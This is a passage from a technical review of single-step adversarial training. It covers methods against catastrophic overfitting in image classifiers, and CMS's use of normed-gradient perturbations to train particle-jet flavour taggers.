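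A random start delays the collapse but does not remove its cause. On CIFAR-10, it moved the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th, according to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). It also works less well at large budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD after random-start training, compared with 30.65% after PGD training.

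Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue instead that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter, because the linear approximation is better over a shorter distance. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, about half of the features have noise with the same sign as the gradient, and clipping sets their change to ε. The changes to the other half are spread evenly between 0 and ε. The root-mean-square change is therefore √(2/3)·ε, or about 0.82ε, which makes the perturbation 18% shorter than a full sign step.

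GradAlign addresses the curvature of the loss directly by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty falls as the cosine between ∇L(x) and ∇L(x + η) rises, where η is random noise within the perturbation budget. If gradients agree throughout the budget, a single step does nearly as well as several. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang et al., 2022) reports that a random start works only up to a budget of about 8/255, whereas GradAlign works up to 16/255 but takes three to four times as long. The extra time removes much of single-step training's speed advantage.

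Researchers have found several remedies that need less computation. Niu and colleagues halved GradAlign's training time by aligning the network's class scores instead of its gradients, then found that adding noise to the image was enough on its own. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes checking for a collapse every 20 batches and, if one has begun, switching to PGD training for the next 20. The 2022 paper on prior-guided initialisation replaces the random start with perturbations from earlier training, which give the single step a better starting point.

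### Choosing the norm from the gradient

All of these methods keep the sign step or add noise to it. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change the norm instead. They noticed that training on sign steps collapsed on CIFAR-10. Training on normed-gradient steps did not collapse, but it gave limited protection against L∞ attacks. They therefore train on the best single step for an Lp norm with p between 2 and infinity. In this step, feature i moves in proportion to |gᵢ|^(q−1), where q = p/(p − 1).

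With a budget of 8/255, low fixed values of p prevented the collapse but gave less robust networks, while high values gave more robustness until the collapse came. One fixed p would not suit every dataset. The best values on CIFAR-10 were about 16 to 32, but networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, tolerated higher values, and CIFAR-100 was more sensitive to the choice.

#### Participation ratio and entropy gap

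Mehouachi and Jabari propose that the collapse happens when a concentrated gradient meets a large L∞ step. To measure concentration they adapt the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, where it estimates how many sites an electron occupies. Their version is

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

PR₁/d is the gradient density from the opening section, which is the squared cosine between the gradient and its sign vector. So PR₁ ranges from 1 to d. For that section's example gradient, (0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.4), PR₁ is 1.8² = 3.24 out of 4.

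The entropy gap uses each component's share of the total, ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁. It is the difference ΔH = H_m − H between two averages of −log ρᵢ:

H = −(ρ₁ log ρ₁ + … + ρ_d log ρ_d), which weights each component by its share,

H_m = −(log ρ₁ + … + log ρ_d)/d, which weights them all equally.

The gap between H and H_m is zero for a perfectly even gradient and positive otherwise. For the four-feature gradient, H is 1.273 and H_m is 1.504, so the gap is 0.231.

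Lowering p from infinity raises q from 1 and turns the step towards the gradient. For q close to 1,

cos θ_p ≈ √(PR₁/d)·(1 + (q − 1)ΔH),

where θ_p is the angle between the Lp step and the gradient. In the example, q = 1.1 (p = 11) gives a predicted cosine of 0.921, and the exact value is 0.920.

Mehouachi and Jabari also state that no Lp step with p ≥ 3 makes a larger angle with the gradient than the sign step does. Their printed proof reverses an inequality, but the claim is true, and it holds for every p ≥ 2. Let q = p/(p − 1), and let φ(t) be the logarithm of Σ|gᵢ|ᵗ, which is convex in t. The logarithm of the cosine between the step and the gradient g is φ(q) − ½φ(2q − 2) plus a constant. Its derivative in q is φ′(q) − φ′(2q − 2). Because φ is convex, this is nonnegative when q ≤ 2, so the cosine is smallest at q = 1, which is the sign step.

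#### The training procedure

Suppose the cosine should be at least τ. Solving the approximation for q gives

q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1)/ΔH.

For each batch, the algorithm then:

1. computes the input gradient and adds a tiny constant to the size of each component, so that none is zero;
2. calculates PR₁ and ΔH, and from them q;
3. perturbs the images with the corresponding Lp step;
4. updates the weights on the perturbed images.

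This takes one gradient computation for the perturbation, as in FGSM, and no random noise.

In practice, Mehouachi and Jabari vary the threshold τ with the gradient, setting it to cos((1 − β)θ), where θ is the current angle between the gradient and its sign vector. With β = 0.01, the value they used for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the required angle is 1% smaller than the sign step's. For the four-feature gradient, this gives p ≈ 107, while β = 0.1, their value for CIFAR-100, gives p ≈ 12.

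#### Results by budget

Mehouachi and Jabari compared their method with random-start FGSM, GradAlign and N-FGSM. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds stronger noise than random-start FGSM and does not clip the perturbation afterwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. The PGD attack takes 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

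| Budget | Adaptive Lp, PGD | Random start, PGD | GradAlign, PGD | N-FGSM, PGD | Adaptive Lp, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.84 | 80.91 | 81.32 | 81.42 | 76.14 | 73.14 |
| 4/255 | 69.62 | 68.24 | 69.80 | 69.10 | 62.12 | 59.81 |
| 8/255 | 51.31 | 0.00 | 50.12 | 49.51 | 42.43 | 41.65 |
| 12/255 | 41.09 | 0.00 | 35.16 | 36.82 | 32.13 | 30.17 |
| 16/255 | 37.16 | 0.00 | 26.24 | 25.11 | 25.89 | 22.50 |

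Under PGD, the methods have nearly equal accuracy at small budgets, but the adaptive method leads N-FGSM by 12 points at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, that lead shrinks to 3.4 points, because the adaptive method's accuracy is 11 points lower than under PGD, while N-FGSM's is less than 3 points lower. The adaptive method's large drop suggests that some of its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking.

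However, the two sets of results probably come from different training runs. At 8/255, random-start training scored 0.00% under PGD but 35.77% under AutoAttack. One network could not produce both figures, because AutoAttack includes versions of PGD. The AutoAttack results are more reliable, and they show a modest but consistent advantage for the adaptive method.

Results on other datasets were similar. On SVHN at 12/255, accuracy under PGD was 36.88% for the adaptive method and 26.17% for N-FGSM. The corresponding figures were 18.41% and 14.29% on CIFAR-100 at 16/255, and 19.79% and 17.12% on ImageNet at 6/255, where plain FGSM scored 0.08%. However, Mehouachi and Jabari took the ImageNet scores for competing methods from an earlier paper. In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the adaptive method did not collapse, but its robustness declined slowly late in training.

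#### Whether concentration is the cause

Both participation ratios dropped sharply when plain FGSM training collapsed. The timing fits the explanation, but a distorted loss could also concentrate gradients as a side effect. The entropy gap is harder to interpret. Mehouachi and Jabari report that it fell along with PR₁, but a more concentrated gradient has a lower H, which by itself widens the gap.

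They also prove that weak noise tends to raise PR₁, and offer this as the reason random starts work. But their proof adds noise to the gradient, while a random start adds it to the image, which may change the gradient quite differently.

The Lp step is also shorter than the sign step. Its Euclidean length is at most ε·d^(1/2−1/p), while the sign step's is ε√d. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 features, the Lp step is at least 22% shorter for p = 32 and at least 39% shorter for p = 16.

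The adaptive rule changes the step's length more than its direction, and it shortens the step more when the gradient is more concentrated. If the gradient's components followed a Laplace distribution, β = 0.01 would give p ≈ 129. The angle between the step and the gradient would fall from 45 degrees to 44.6, and the step would become 6.5% shorter. For a much more concentrated gradient, with log-normal component sizes and a PR₁ of 56, p would be about 39. The angle would fall from 82.2 degrees to 81.4, and the step would become 23% shorter.

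### Setting the step size from curvature

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign step's direction but explicitly adjusts its size. It starts from a plot of accuracy under FGSM at many budgets for a collapsed network trained at a single fixed budget. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. For steps in the opposite direction, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to classify correctly where the training step lands but not between that point and the original input. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder form in networks that were trained at a fixed budget and resisted attacks only at that budget.

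The warning signal PertAlign is the cosine between the input gradients at the start and end of the attack step. It adds almost no computation, because the weight update already requires a backward pass at the perturbed image. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

The step-size rule comes from a quadratic approximation. Let s = sign(g), and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along the step,

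L(x + αs) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·sᵀHs.

If the loss curves downwards along s, this is largest at α* = −‖g‖₁/(sᵀHs). Computing H would be expensive, but the gradient g′ at the end of a step of size α already contains what the formula needs, since s·g′ ≈ ‖g‖₁ + α·sᵀHs. Substituting gives

α* = α/(1 − v), where v = s·g′/‖g‖₁.

The ratio v is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If v = 1, the loss is still rising as fast as it was at the start, and a longer step is safe. If v = 0, the step has just reached the top of the curve, and if v is negative, the step went past it.

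SORA replaces the α on the right with a constant of 0.02, uses a moving average of v from earlier batches, and caps the resulting step size α* at twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, the step size is 0.04 when v = 0.5 and reaches the cap of 0.063 when v is about 0.68. SORA then adds uniform noise to the image and moves each pixel by a random amount between 0 and α* in the gradient's direction, without clipping the total perturbation to the budget.

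Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset. PathMNIST, a collection of small pathology images, was hard for earlier methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255. AAER is a 2024 method that penalises perturbed examples whose loss is lower than the clean image's.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
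|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

The rival methods used their best published settings without tuning for each dataset, which partly explains why they failed almost completely on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse elsewhere.

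On PathMNIST, the full method reached 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Removing the curvature-based step size reduced accuracy to 17.23%, and clamping the step size reduced it to 34.08%. Removing the random step size for each pixel left it almost unchanged at 45.35%. The benefit on this dataset therefore came mostly from matching the step size to the curvature. On CIFAR-10, the curvature rule gave the largest allowed step almost throughout training, so it contributed little beyond a larger step.

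### Bounding the loss instead of changing the step

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss that training minimises. Let f(x) be the network's logits, the raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities, and let Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the change that the perturbation causes in them. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is a convex function of the logits with limited curvature, which leads to the bound

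L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + Δ·∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

Here ∇L is the derivative with respect to the logits, which equals the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class. The right-hand side replaces the usual adversarial loss. Its terms penalise errors on the clean image, changes that favour wrong classes, and any large change in the scores.

Suppose a network has two classes, the first of which is correct, and a perturbation changes their logits from (2, 0) to (0, 1). The loss rises from 0.127 to 1.313. The upper bound on the perturbed loss is the sum of the clean loss (0.127), the first-order change in the loss (0.358) and a quarter of the squared distance between the two logit vectors (1.25), which comes to 1.735. Minimising this bound penalises the size of the change in the logits as well as their final values.

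You and Lee tested the bound with existing methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using ResNet-18. They either applied it throughout training or gradually replaced it with the usual loss. The figures are percentage accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training attack | Usual loss | Bound throughout | Bound faded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.34 | 38.48 | 39.31 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17 | 47.00 | 46.60 |
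| GradAlign | 45.75 | 47.33 | 46.74 |
| FGSM with stored perturbations | 48.41 | 48.35 | 48.58 |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.33 | 49.91 | 49.02 |

The best single-step method scored 48.58%, slightly higher than PGD training with the usual loss, and took about half as long to train (1.19 hours, compared with 2.34). Most of its score comes from the stored perturbations, since the bound added only 0.17 points.

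Random-start FGSM got worse by 4 to 5 points. The inequality limits the loss only at the δ the attack supplies, not at the worst point within the budget. You and Lee suggest that random-start FGSM often supplies poor perturbations, and that the bound then smooths the loss in the wrong places. Their 43.34% for this method also depends on early stopping. They kept the version of each network that did best under PGD during training, so a collapse late in training would not appear in the table.

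### Length and shape as separate causes

A longer sign step makes a collapse in robustness more likely. When Mehouachi and Jabari used AutoAttack to test models trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.58% at a budget of 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. The rule for choosing the step's direction was the same at both budgets.

But length cannot be the whole cause, because some methods make longer perturbations and do not collapse. The plain sign step has a root-mean-square change of ε per pixel. For N-FGSM with noise of up to 2ε per pixel, the figure is √(7/3)·ε, or 1.53ε, if the noise is independent of the gradient's signs. SORA's largest setting, used for most of its CIFAR-10 training, gives 1.29ε. These results contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument if it means that only shorter perturbations can prevent a collapse.

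Varying the size of the sign step is not enough to prevent gradient masking either. Kurakin and colleagues drew a different budget for every image, and their network still masked its gradients. Changing the budget only moves the perturbed image along one line. N-FGSM and SORA add independent noise to every pixel and do not clip the total perturbation to the budget, so their perturbed images also vary in directions off that line. A network would then have to distort its loss over a much larger region to make the step fail. This explanation fits the results so far, although SORA's scores on PathMNIST show that noise alone is not always enough when the loss curves sharply.

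The evidence about shape is much weaker, because the experiments changed length at the same time. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of step. Their printed formula gives the normed-gradient step a Euclidean length of ε, while the sign step's length is ε√d. With about 268,000 pixel values, the normed-gradient step was roughly 500 times shorter, so its poor results are weak evidence about its direction. The comparison that prompted Mehouachi and Jabari to study the norm has a similar problem. They compared sign steps of 8/255 per pixel value with normed-gradient steps of Euclidean length 32/255, which are about 14 times shorter on CIFAR-10.

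To isolate the effect of shape, researchers would have to compare Lp steps and sign steps of equal length. An Lp step with p = 16 and a budget of 8/255 is at most as long as a sign step of 4.8/255, and training with the plain sign step did not collapse at 4/255. The stability at low p may therefore come entirely from the shorter step.

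## The normed gradient method in particle-jet classification

Particle physicists use single-step attacks to prepare classifiers for simulation errors rather than for attackers. They train the classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to recorded ones. The simulations contain errors of unknown size and kind, so physicists use adversarial perturbations as a substitute for those errors. Physicists at CMS, one of the large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), first trained on sign steps. When a newer network collapsed under that training, they switched to steps that preserve the relative sizes of the gradient's components.

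### Jets, flavour and imperfect simulations

Proton collisions at the LHC often produce quarks and gluons, each of which turns into a narrow spray of particles, called a jet, before reaching the detector. A jet's flavour is the kind of quark or gluon that started it, and a classifier that predicts it is called a tagger. Much of the LHC's research relies on taggers, for example to identify decays of the Higgs boson, which decays into a pair of bottom (b) quarks about 60% of the time.

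A particle containing a b quark lives for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough to travel millimetres before it decays. The tracks of its decay products therefore start away from the collision point, at a secondary vertex. Traced backwards, these tracks miss the collision point by a distance called the impact parameter. Charm (c) jets show the same signs more weakly. Light jets, which come from gluons or from up, down and strange quarks, mostly lack them.

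Physicists train taggers on simulated jets because only a simulation supplies the true flavour of every jet. Errors can enter when the simulation models the first collision, the shower of particles that follows, or the detector's response. De Moor (2024), in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis on CMS taggers, explains how the experiment corrects for these errors afterwards. For each flavour, physicists measure the tagger's efficiency, which is the share of jets that score above a chosen threshold, and calculate a scale factor:

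scale factor = efficiency in recorded data / efficiency in simulation.

If a tagger keeps 73% of b jets in simulation but only 60% in recorded data, the scale factor is 0.82. Multiplying predictions based on the simulation by this factor corrects them but does not recover the b jets the tagger missed.

Physicists commonly check a simulation by comparing histograms of single features with recorded data. Errors too small to notice in any one histogram could still add up in a tagger with hundreds of inputs, just as many small pixel changes add up in an image classifier. In 2019 Nachman and Shimmin proposed using adversarial attacks to model such errors.

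### The sign step on a 184-feature tagger

In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) tried this on a public dataset of 11.5 million simulated jets. Their tagger was a plain network with five hidden layers of 100 units. It took 184 input features describing the jet as a whole and up to six of the tracks that most clearly missed the collision point. It output a probability for each of three classes: b, c and light.

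Every feature was rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an FGSM budget of ε = 0.05 allows a shift of 5% of a standard deviation. The attack left whole-number features (such as the number of tracks) and placeholders for missing values unchanged, and it moved no feature by more than 25% of its original physical value. Because of the 25% limit, a feature with a value close to zero hardly moves, so the attack is weaker than a full sign step.

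At ε = 0.05, the largest budget in the performance tests, the histograms of the four plotted features barely changed, and the differences stayed within the 10 to 20% by which simulation and recorded data typically disagree. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If a feature follows a normal distribution and every jet shifts by 0.05 standard deviations in the same direction, the height of the histogram changes by about 5% at one standard deviation from the mean and 10% at two. When jets shift in both directions, the changes partly cancel.

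The attack degraded the tagger much more than it changed the histograms. Stein and colleagues measured the tagger's performance by the AUC, the probability that it gives a random b jet a higher score than a random light jet. The AUC fell from 0.946 to 0.883, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly more than doubled, from 5.4% to 11.7%. At a threshold that lets through 1% of light jets, the share of b jets kept fell from 73% to 60%, the figures used in the scale-factor example above. Longer training improved the tagger on unmodified jets but made it worse on attacked ones.

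They then trained a second tagger entirely on perturbed jets, using sign steps with ε = 0.01 and without the 25% rule. On unmodified jets, it had the same AUC as the ordinary tagger for b against light jets, and 0.757 instead of 0.759 for c against light jets. Under attack, its AUC for c against light jets fell by 8.2%, compared with 21% for the ordinary tagger, and there was no label leaking.

Simulation errors do not depend on the tagger's gradient, so they are very unlikely to point in the worst direction. Stein and colleagues therefore also tested distortions that do not use the gradient. In one test they added random noise, and in another they shifted all features up together, or all down, by 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on how badly existing simulations reproduced similar features. The adversarially trained tagger did better than the ordinary one each time, though by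 a smaller margin than under FGSM. With random noise, it lost about half as much AUC. These tests are better evidence about real simulation errors than the attack is, but the study used no recorded collisions.

### The objection to equal shifts

*Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (Stein, 2023) maps the loss around a single jet to see what adversarial training changed. The map covers shifts of up to half a standard deviation either way in the jet's transverse momentum and its angle to the beam, on a grid of 500 × 500 points. The ordinary tagger's loss rises in one clear direction, while the adversarially trained tagger's loss surface is flatter and almost unaffected by the angle.

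On the flatter surface, several directions raise the loss about equally, but the sign function always gives just one of them. This led Stein to object more broadly that FGSM can only shift a feature by +ε or −ε, which makes the perturbation fairly predictable, and that it treats the features independently, which removes the correlations between them. As a remedy, Stein proposed the normed-gradient step, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs.

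Stein expected the new step to be harder for a network to predict, to include correlations between features, and to be hard to spot in one-dimensional histograms, but did not test it. A later thesis, *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), introduced it to particle physics as the Normed Gradient Method (NGM) and combined it with a transformer network in CMS's official reconstruction software.

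Work on image classifiers supports the point about predictability, since Kurakin and colleagues attributed label leaking to the simplicity of the sign step. The point about correlations is much weaker, as the formulas show.

### Two versions of the step

De Moor sets out two attacks. In the first, NGM, each feature's change is

δᵢ = ε·σᵢ·gᵢ/‖g‖₂,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. De Moor estimates it from the middle 90% of the feature's values, using about 5% of the training data. The factor is there because a tagger's inputs have very different scales. A secondary vertex's share of the jet's energy is a fraction, for example, while the significance of its displacement (the distance divided by its uncertainty) can reach 80.

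The second attack, the Rectified Normed Gradient Method (R-NGM), drops σᵢ:

δᵢ = ε·gᵢ/‖g‖₂.

De Moor drops the sign function, arguing that the gradient already measures how important each feature is. The argument starts from integrated gradients, a method that credits each feature with part of a network's output by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. If the neutral input is an "empty" jet of zeros, the path has only one step, and the loss is used in place of the output, then the credit for feature i is xᵢgᵢ. FGSM, NGM and R-NGM then look like variations on this product.

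But the product xᵢgᵢ contains the feature's value as well as its gradient, and the gradient alone depends on the units. Recording a distance in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its gradient component ten times smaller but does not change the product or the feature's importance. If the inputs have different scales, NGM is therefore closer to the attribution method than R-NGM is, because NGM multiplies the gradient by a typical size of the feature.

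NGM also has a scaling problem, because it takes the gradient gᵢ in the original units and applies it in standardised ones. Suppose we measure every feature in standard deviations, zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ. The gradient with respect to zᵢ is σᵢgᵢ, so the steepest step of a given Euclidean length in these units is proportional to σᵢgᵢ. Converting that step back to the original units multiplies it by σᵢ again, which gives σᵢ²gᵢ, whereas NGM's step has only one factor of σᵢ.

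| Step | Change to feature i, original units | Change to feature i, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| R-NGM | proportional to gᵢ | proportional to gᵢ/σᵢ |
| NGM | proportional to σᵢgᵢ | proportional to gᵢ |
| Steepest step in standardised units | proportional to σᵢ²gᵢ | proportional to σᵢgᵢ |

The difference can be large. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and moving either by one standard deviation would raise the loss equally. Their gradients are then in the ratio 1 to 100. Measured in standard deviations, the steepest step moves both features equally far, NGM moves the narrow feature 100 times as far as the wide one, and R-NGM moves it 10,000 times as far.

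These differences disappear if every input has the same standard deviation, as in the 2022 study. NGM and R-NGM are then the same step.

### Training the Particle Transformer

The Particle Transformer made the change of method necessary. This network treats a jet as an unordered set of particles and also uses the relationships between pairs of particles. De Moor's version takes up to 26 charged particles, 25 neutral particles and 5 secondary vertices as input, and the dataset contained about 50 million simulated jets.

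CMS had already used FGSM to train an older tagger, DeepJet. Stein describes that work as a success because better agreement between simulation and recorded data accompanied the greater robustness, most clearly for light jets. De Moor stresses that the training made DeepJet worse at tagging unmodified jets.

FGSM training failed completely on the Particle Transformer. The network lost its resistance to other attacks, as image classifiers do in catastrophic overfitting, but unlike them it also performed worse on unmodified inputs. Changing ε and the learning rate did not help. De Moor reports no scores for these runs, so we can't tell how sudden the collapse was or which values of ε led to it.

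The obvious alternative was multi-step training. The Particle Transformer took about a day to train normally, and training with six-step PGD would have taken about a week, the longest De Moor could allow for one run. The other attacks in the literature were even slower.

The new training procedure differs from the old one in more than the attack. In each epoch, half of the updates use unmodified jets and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other half use perturbed jets and minimise

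CE(x + δ, y) + λ·KL(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where CE is the cross-entropy on the perturbed jet and p is the network's list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the perturbed jet differ from those for the original. The second term therefore penalises any change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. De Moor adapted this loss from an existing defence called TRADES and set λ to 1, after finding that the value made little difference until it reached about 50, when training stopped converging. The half-and-half split was a concession to the time limit.

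De Moor then looked for the largest budgets that did not harm performance on unmodified jets, and found ε = 0.01 for NGM and ε = 0.002 for R-NGM. These budgets are in different units, so NGM's step is not necessarily five times longer. With the same gradient, R-NGM moves a feature further than NGM if σᵢ is below 0.2, and less far if σᵢ is above 0.2.

The NGM could have prevented the collapse either by keeping the gradient's proportions or by taking a shorter step, and both explanations are equally good. An average jet in the dataset has eleven charged particles, four neutral ones and one secondary vertex. These fill about 210 features according to De Moor's list of inputs, not counting the particles' momenta. A sign step that moves each feature by 0.01 standard deviations has a Euclidean length of about 0.15 in standardised units. The NGM formula with ε = 0.01 gives a length of 0.01, about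 a fifteenth of that. An equally short FGSM step would move each feature by about 0.0007 standard deviations, and De Moor does not say whether any of the failed runs used a step that small.

The new loss is a less likely explanation, because CMS also trained a Particle Transformer called RobustParT on NGM without the TRADES-style loss, and De Moor reports no collapse in that case.

### What the robustness tests cover

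De Moor compared the ROC curves of three Particle Transformers, one trained only on unmodified jets, one trained with NGM, and one trained with R-NGM. These curves plot the share of other jets that a tagger accepts against the share of b jets (or c jets) that it accepts. The three curves nearly coincide on unmodified jets. Under FGSM, NGM and R-NGM attacks, both adversarially trained networks did clearly better than the one trained only on unmodified jets. The R-NGM-trained network was the most robust overall, and it matched the NGM-trained network even under NGM attacks.

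To check for gradient masking, De Moor computed NGM and R-NGM perturbations on the ordinary network and applied them to the other two. These transferred perturbations did less damage than perturbations computed directly on those two networks. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite in ImageNet networks with gradient masking, so De Moor's result is some evidence against masking.

The chapter's tests do not justify De Moor's conclusion that gradient masking is absent. All the perturbations came from a single step, and all the transferred ones came from a single network, whose gradients may point in directions that have little effect on the robust networks' outputs. The chapter includes no multi-step attack and no random start, the tests that exposed false robustness in image classifiers. Time was a good reason not to train on PGD, but testing with it takes much less computation. Running 20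 steps on 100,000 jets takes two million gradient computations, less than 5% of one epoch of training.

The chapter's other evidence is the average L2 norm of the input gradient, which De Moor measured separately for each type of input:

| Type of input | Trained on unmodified jets only | Trained with NGM | Trained with R-NGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged particles | 0.05881 | 0.01098 | 0.00590 |
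| Neutral particles | 0.01032 | 0.01518 | 0.00057 |
| Secondary vertices | 0.00133 | 0.00059 | 0.00023 |

R-NGM training reduced the gradient norm about tenfold for charged particles, eighteenfold for neutral particles and sixfold for secondary vertices. These ratios are more useful than the printed norms, which may include an extra factor, such as division by the number of jets in a batch. Taken literally, the norms for the ordinary network imply that an R-NGM step of 0.002 would raise its average loss by only about 0.0001 to first order, which is hard to reconcile with the clear drop in performance in the ROC curves.

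De Moor treats low gradients as a new measure of robustness. Lyu and colleagues' argument implies that training on normed-gradient steps, as R-NGM does, in effect adds ε‖g‖₂ to the loss. A low ‖g‖₂ therefore shows that training reduced the term it penalized, and a network with masked gradients could have a low ‖g‖₂ too.

The one number that rose, NGM's gradient for neutral particles, has a likely explanation in the formula. NGM's first-order gain is

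g·δ = ε·(σ₁g₁² + … + σ_dg_d²)/‖g‖₂,

so the training puts little pressure on the gradients of features with a small σᵢ. De Moor's inputs for neutral particles are all of this kind: fractions, weights, small angular distances and a yes-or-no flag for photons. The inputs for charged particles include impact-parameter significances, which spread over a much wider range. De Moor also suspects that the σᵢ factors suit the neutral particles badly. R-NGM puts equal pressure on every gradient component, which in this case helped the narrow features.

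### Whether the steps preserve correlations

De Moor calls NGM "effective in preserving correlations", and Stein gave this as one reason for moving away from FGSM, but neither measured how well it preserves them. A direct test would compare the correlation matrix of the jets before and after the attack, for a sign step and a normed-gradient step of equal length.

The two formulas do not support the claim. In both, the change to feature i depends on that feature's gradient and on the norm ‖g‖₂, which is the same for every feature. In NGM it also depends on the feature's standard deviation. Neither formula contains a covariance, so neither uses information about which features vary together in real jets.

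In both NGM and FGSM, the change to one track depends on the other tracks because the gradient depends on the whole jet, so this dependence does not distinguish the two methods. The gradient describes how the features affect the network's output, which can be quite different from how they occur together. If a tagger relies on the difference between two features that normally rise and fall together, both methods push them apart.

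Keeping the gradient's proportions can disrupt correlations between features more than using only its sign. Suppose two features are positively correlated and both have positive gradients, one large and one small. The sign step increases both by the same amount, which is consistent with the correlation. The normed-gradient step increases the first feature but barely changes the second.

NGM and R-NGM can make De Moor's inputs inconsistent with one another. For every charged particle, the inputs include the dot product of the particle's momentum with the jet's momentum, and that dot product divided by the size of the jet's momentum. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the jet's momentum, which must be the same for every particle in the jet. The attacks change the two numbers separately for each particle, so afterward eleven particles can give eleven different values for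 the same jet. The FGSM study had a similar flaw. Stein and colleagues point out that when they changed the tracks, they did not update the jet-level features calculated from them.

The normed gradient does preserve the relative size of the features' contributions to the gradient. Stein mentions this too, and the two ideas seem to have merged. The CMS presentation *UParT* (Sarkar, 2024) makes the narrower claim that R-NGM preserves the mapping of feature importance, which is more accurate as long as the features have comparable scales.

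NGM at ε = 0.01 probably leaves most correlations almost unchanged because the step is short. If σᵢ is each feature's true standard deviation, no covariance between two features can change by more than about 0.014 in standardised units. This bound holds whatever the step's direction, so it also applies to a sign step of the same length. Even a change this small can break a relation that real jets always satisfy, like the one between the two dot products.

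### UParT and recorded collisions

CMS used R-NGM to train the Unified Particle Transformer (UParT), a larger network that also identifies jets from strange quarks and tau particles and estimates corrections to the jet's energy. De Moor trained it on about 30 million simulated jets with ε = 0.001, half the earlier budget, because this was the best value that kept performance on unmodified jets. A second UParT, trained in the same way but without attacks, served as the comparison. The R-NGM version matched it on unmodified jets and did better under NGM and R-NGM attacks, including R-NGM perturbations computed on the second network. Sarkar reports the same kind of gain for a version of UParT that CMS retrained for collisions between lead nuclei. (One of Sarkar's spare slides labels the attack FGSM, but the main slides and the thesis both name R-NGM.)

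UParT is also a better tagger than its predecessors. CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares five taggers on simulated top-quark events. The table gives the percentage of b jets each tagger keeps when it lets through a fixed share of all other jets.

| Tagger | Adversarial training | 10% let through | 1% let through | 0.1% let through |
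|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | none | 93.6 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| RobustParT | NGM | 90.9 | 81.7 | 68.7 |
| ParticleNet | none | 95.2 | 85.8 | 70.6 |
| UParT, first version | R-NGM | 95.1 | 85.4 | 71.8 |
| UParT, second version | yes, attack not named | 95.5 | 85.9 | 73.4 |

These scores are weak evidence about R-NGM, because the taggers also differ in architecture, input features and training data. For instance, the second version of UParT has nearly three times as many parameters as the first and was trained on twice as many jets.

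In the 2025 comparison, RobustParT falls behind the older DeepJet at the two looser thresholds, although it beat DeepJet at every threshold in De Moor's tests. The comparison used simulations of the detector as it was in 2024, after parts of its innermost layers had stopped working. A tagger trained for robustness ought to cope well with such a change. However, the two sets of tests count the other jets differently, so this is only weak evidence that NGM training did not help with this shift.

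The training was meant to improve agreement with recorded data, and the most direct evidence on this is a set of plots in De Moor's thesis. They compare tagger scores in simulation with scores in collisions that CMS recorded in 2022, before any calibration, using events with an electron, a muon and jets. The two UParT networks differ only in their adversarial training, so comparing them isolates its effect. At low scores, the R-NGM version agreed with the data better than the ordinary version did, and slightly better than ParticleNet. It also agreed better than both at the very highest scores. De Moor calls these results preliminary and does not quantify the improvement, so readers have to judge it from the ratio of data to simulation under each histogram.

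De Moor reports that RobustParT's scale factors showed no significant improvement over those of ParticleNet, which had no adversarial training. The networks have different architectures, which could hide a benefit from NGM. De Moor suggests that the gain in robustness was too small relative to the simulation errors.

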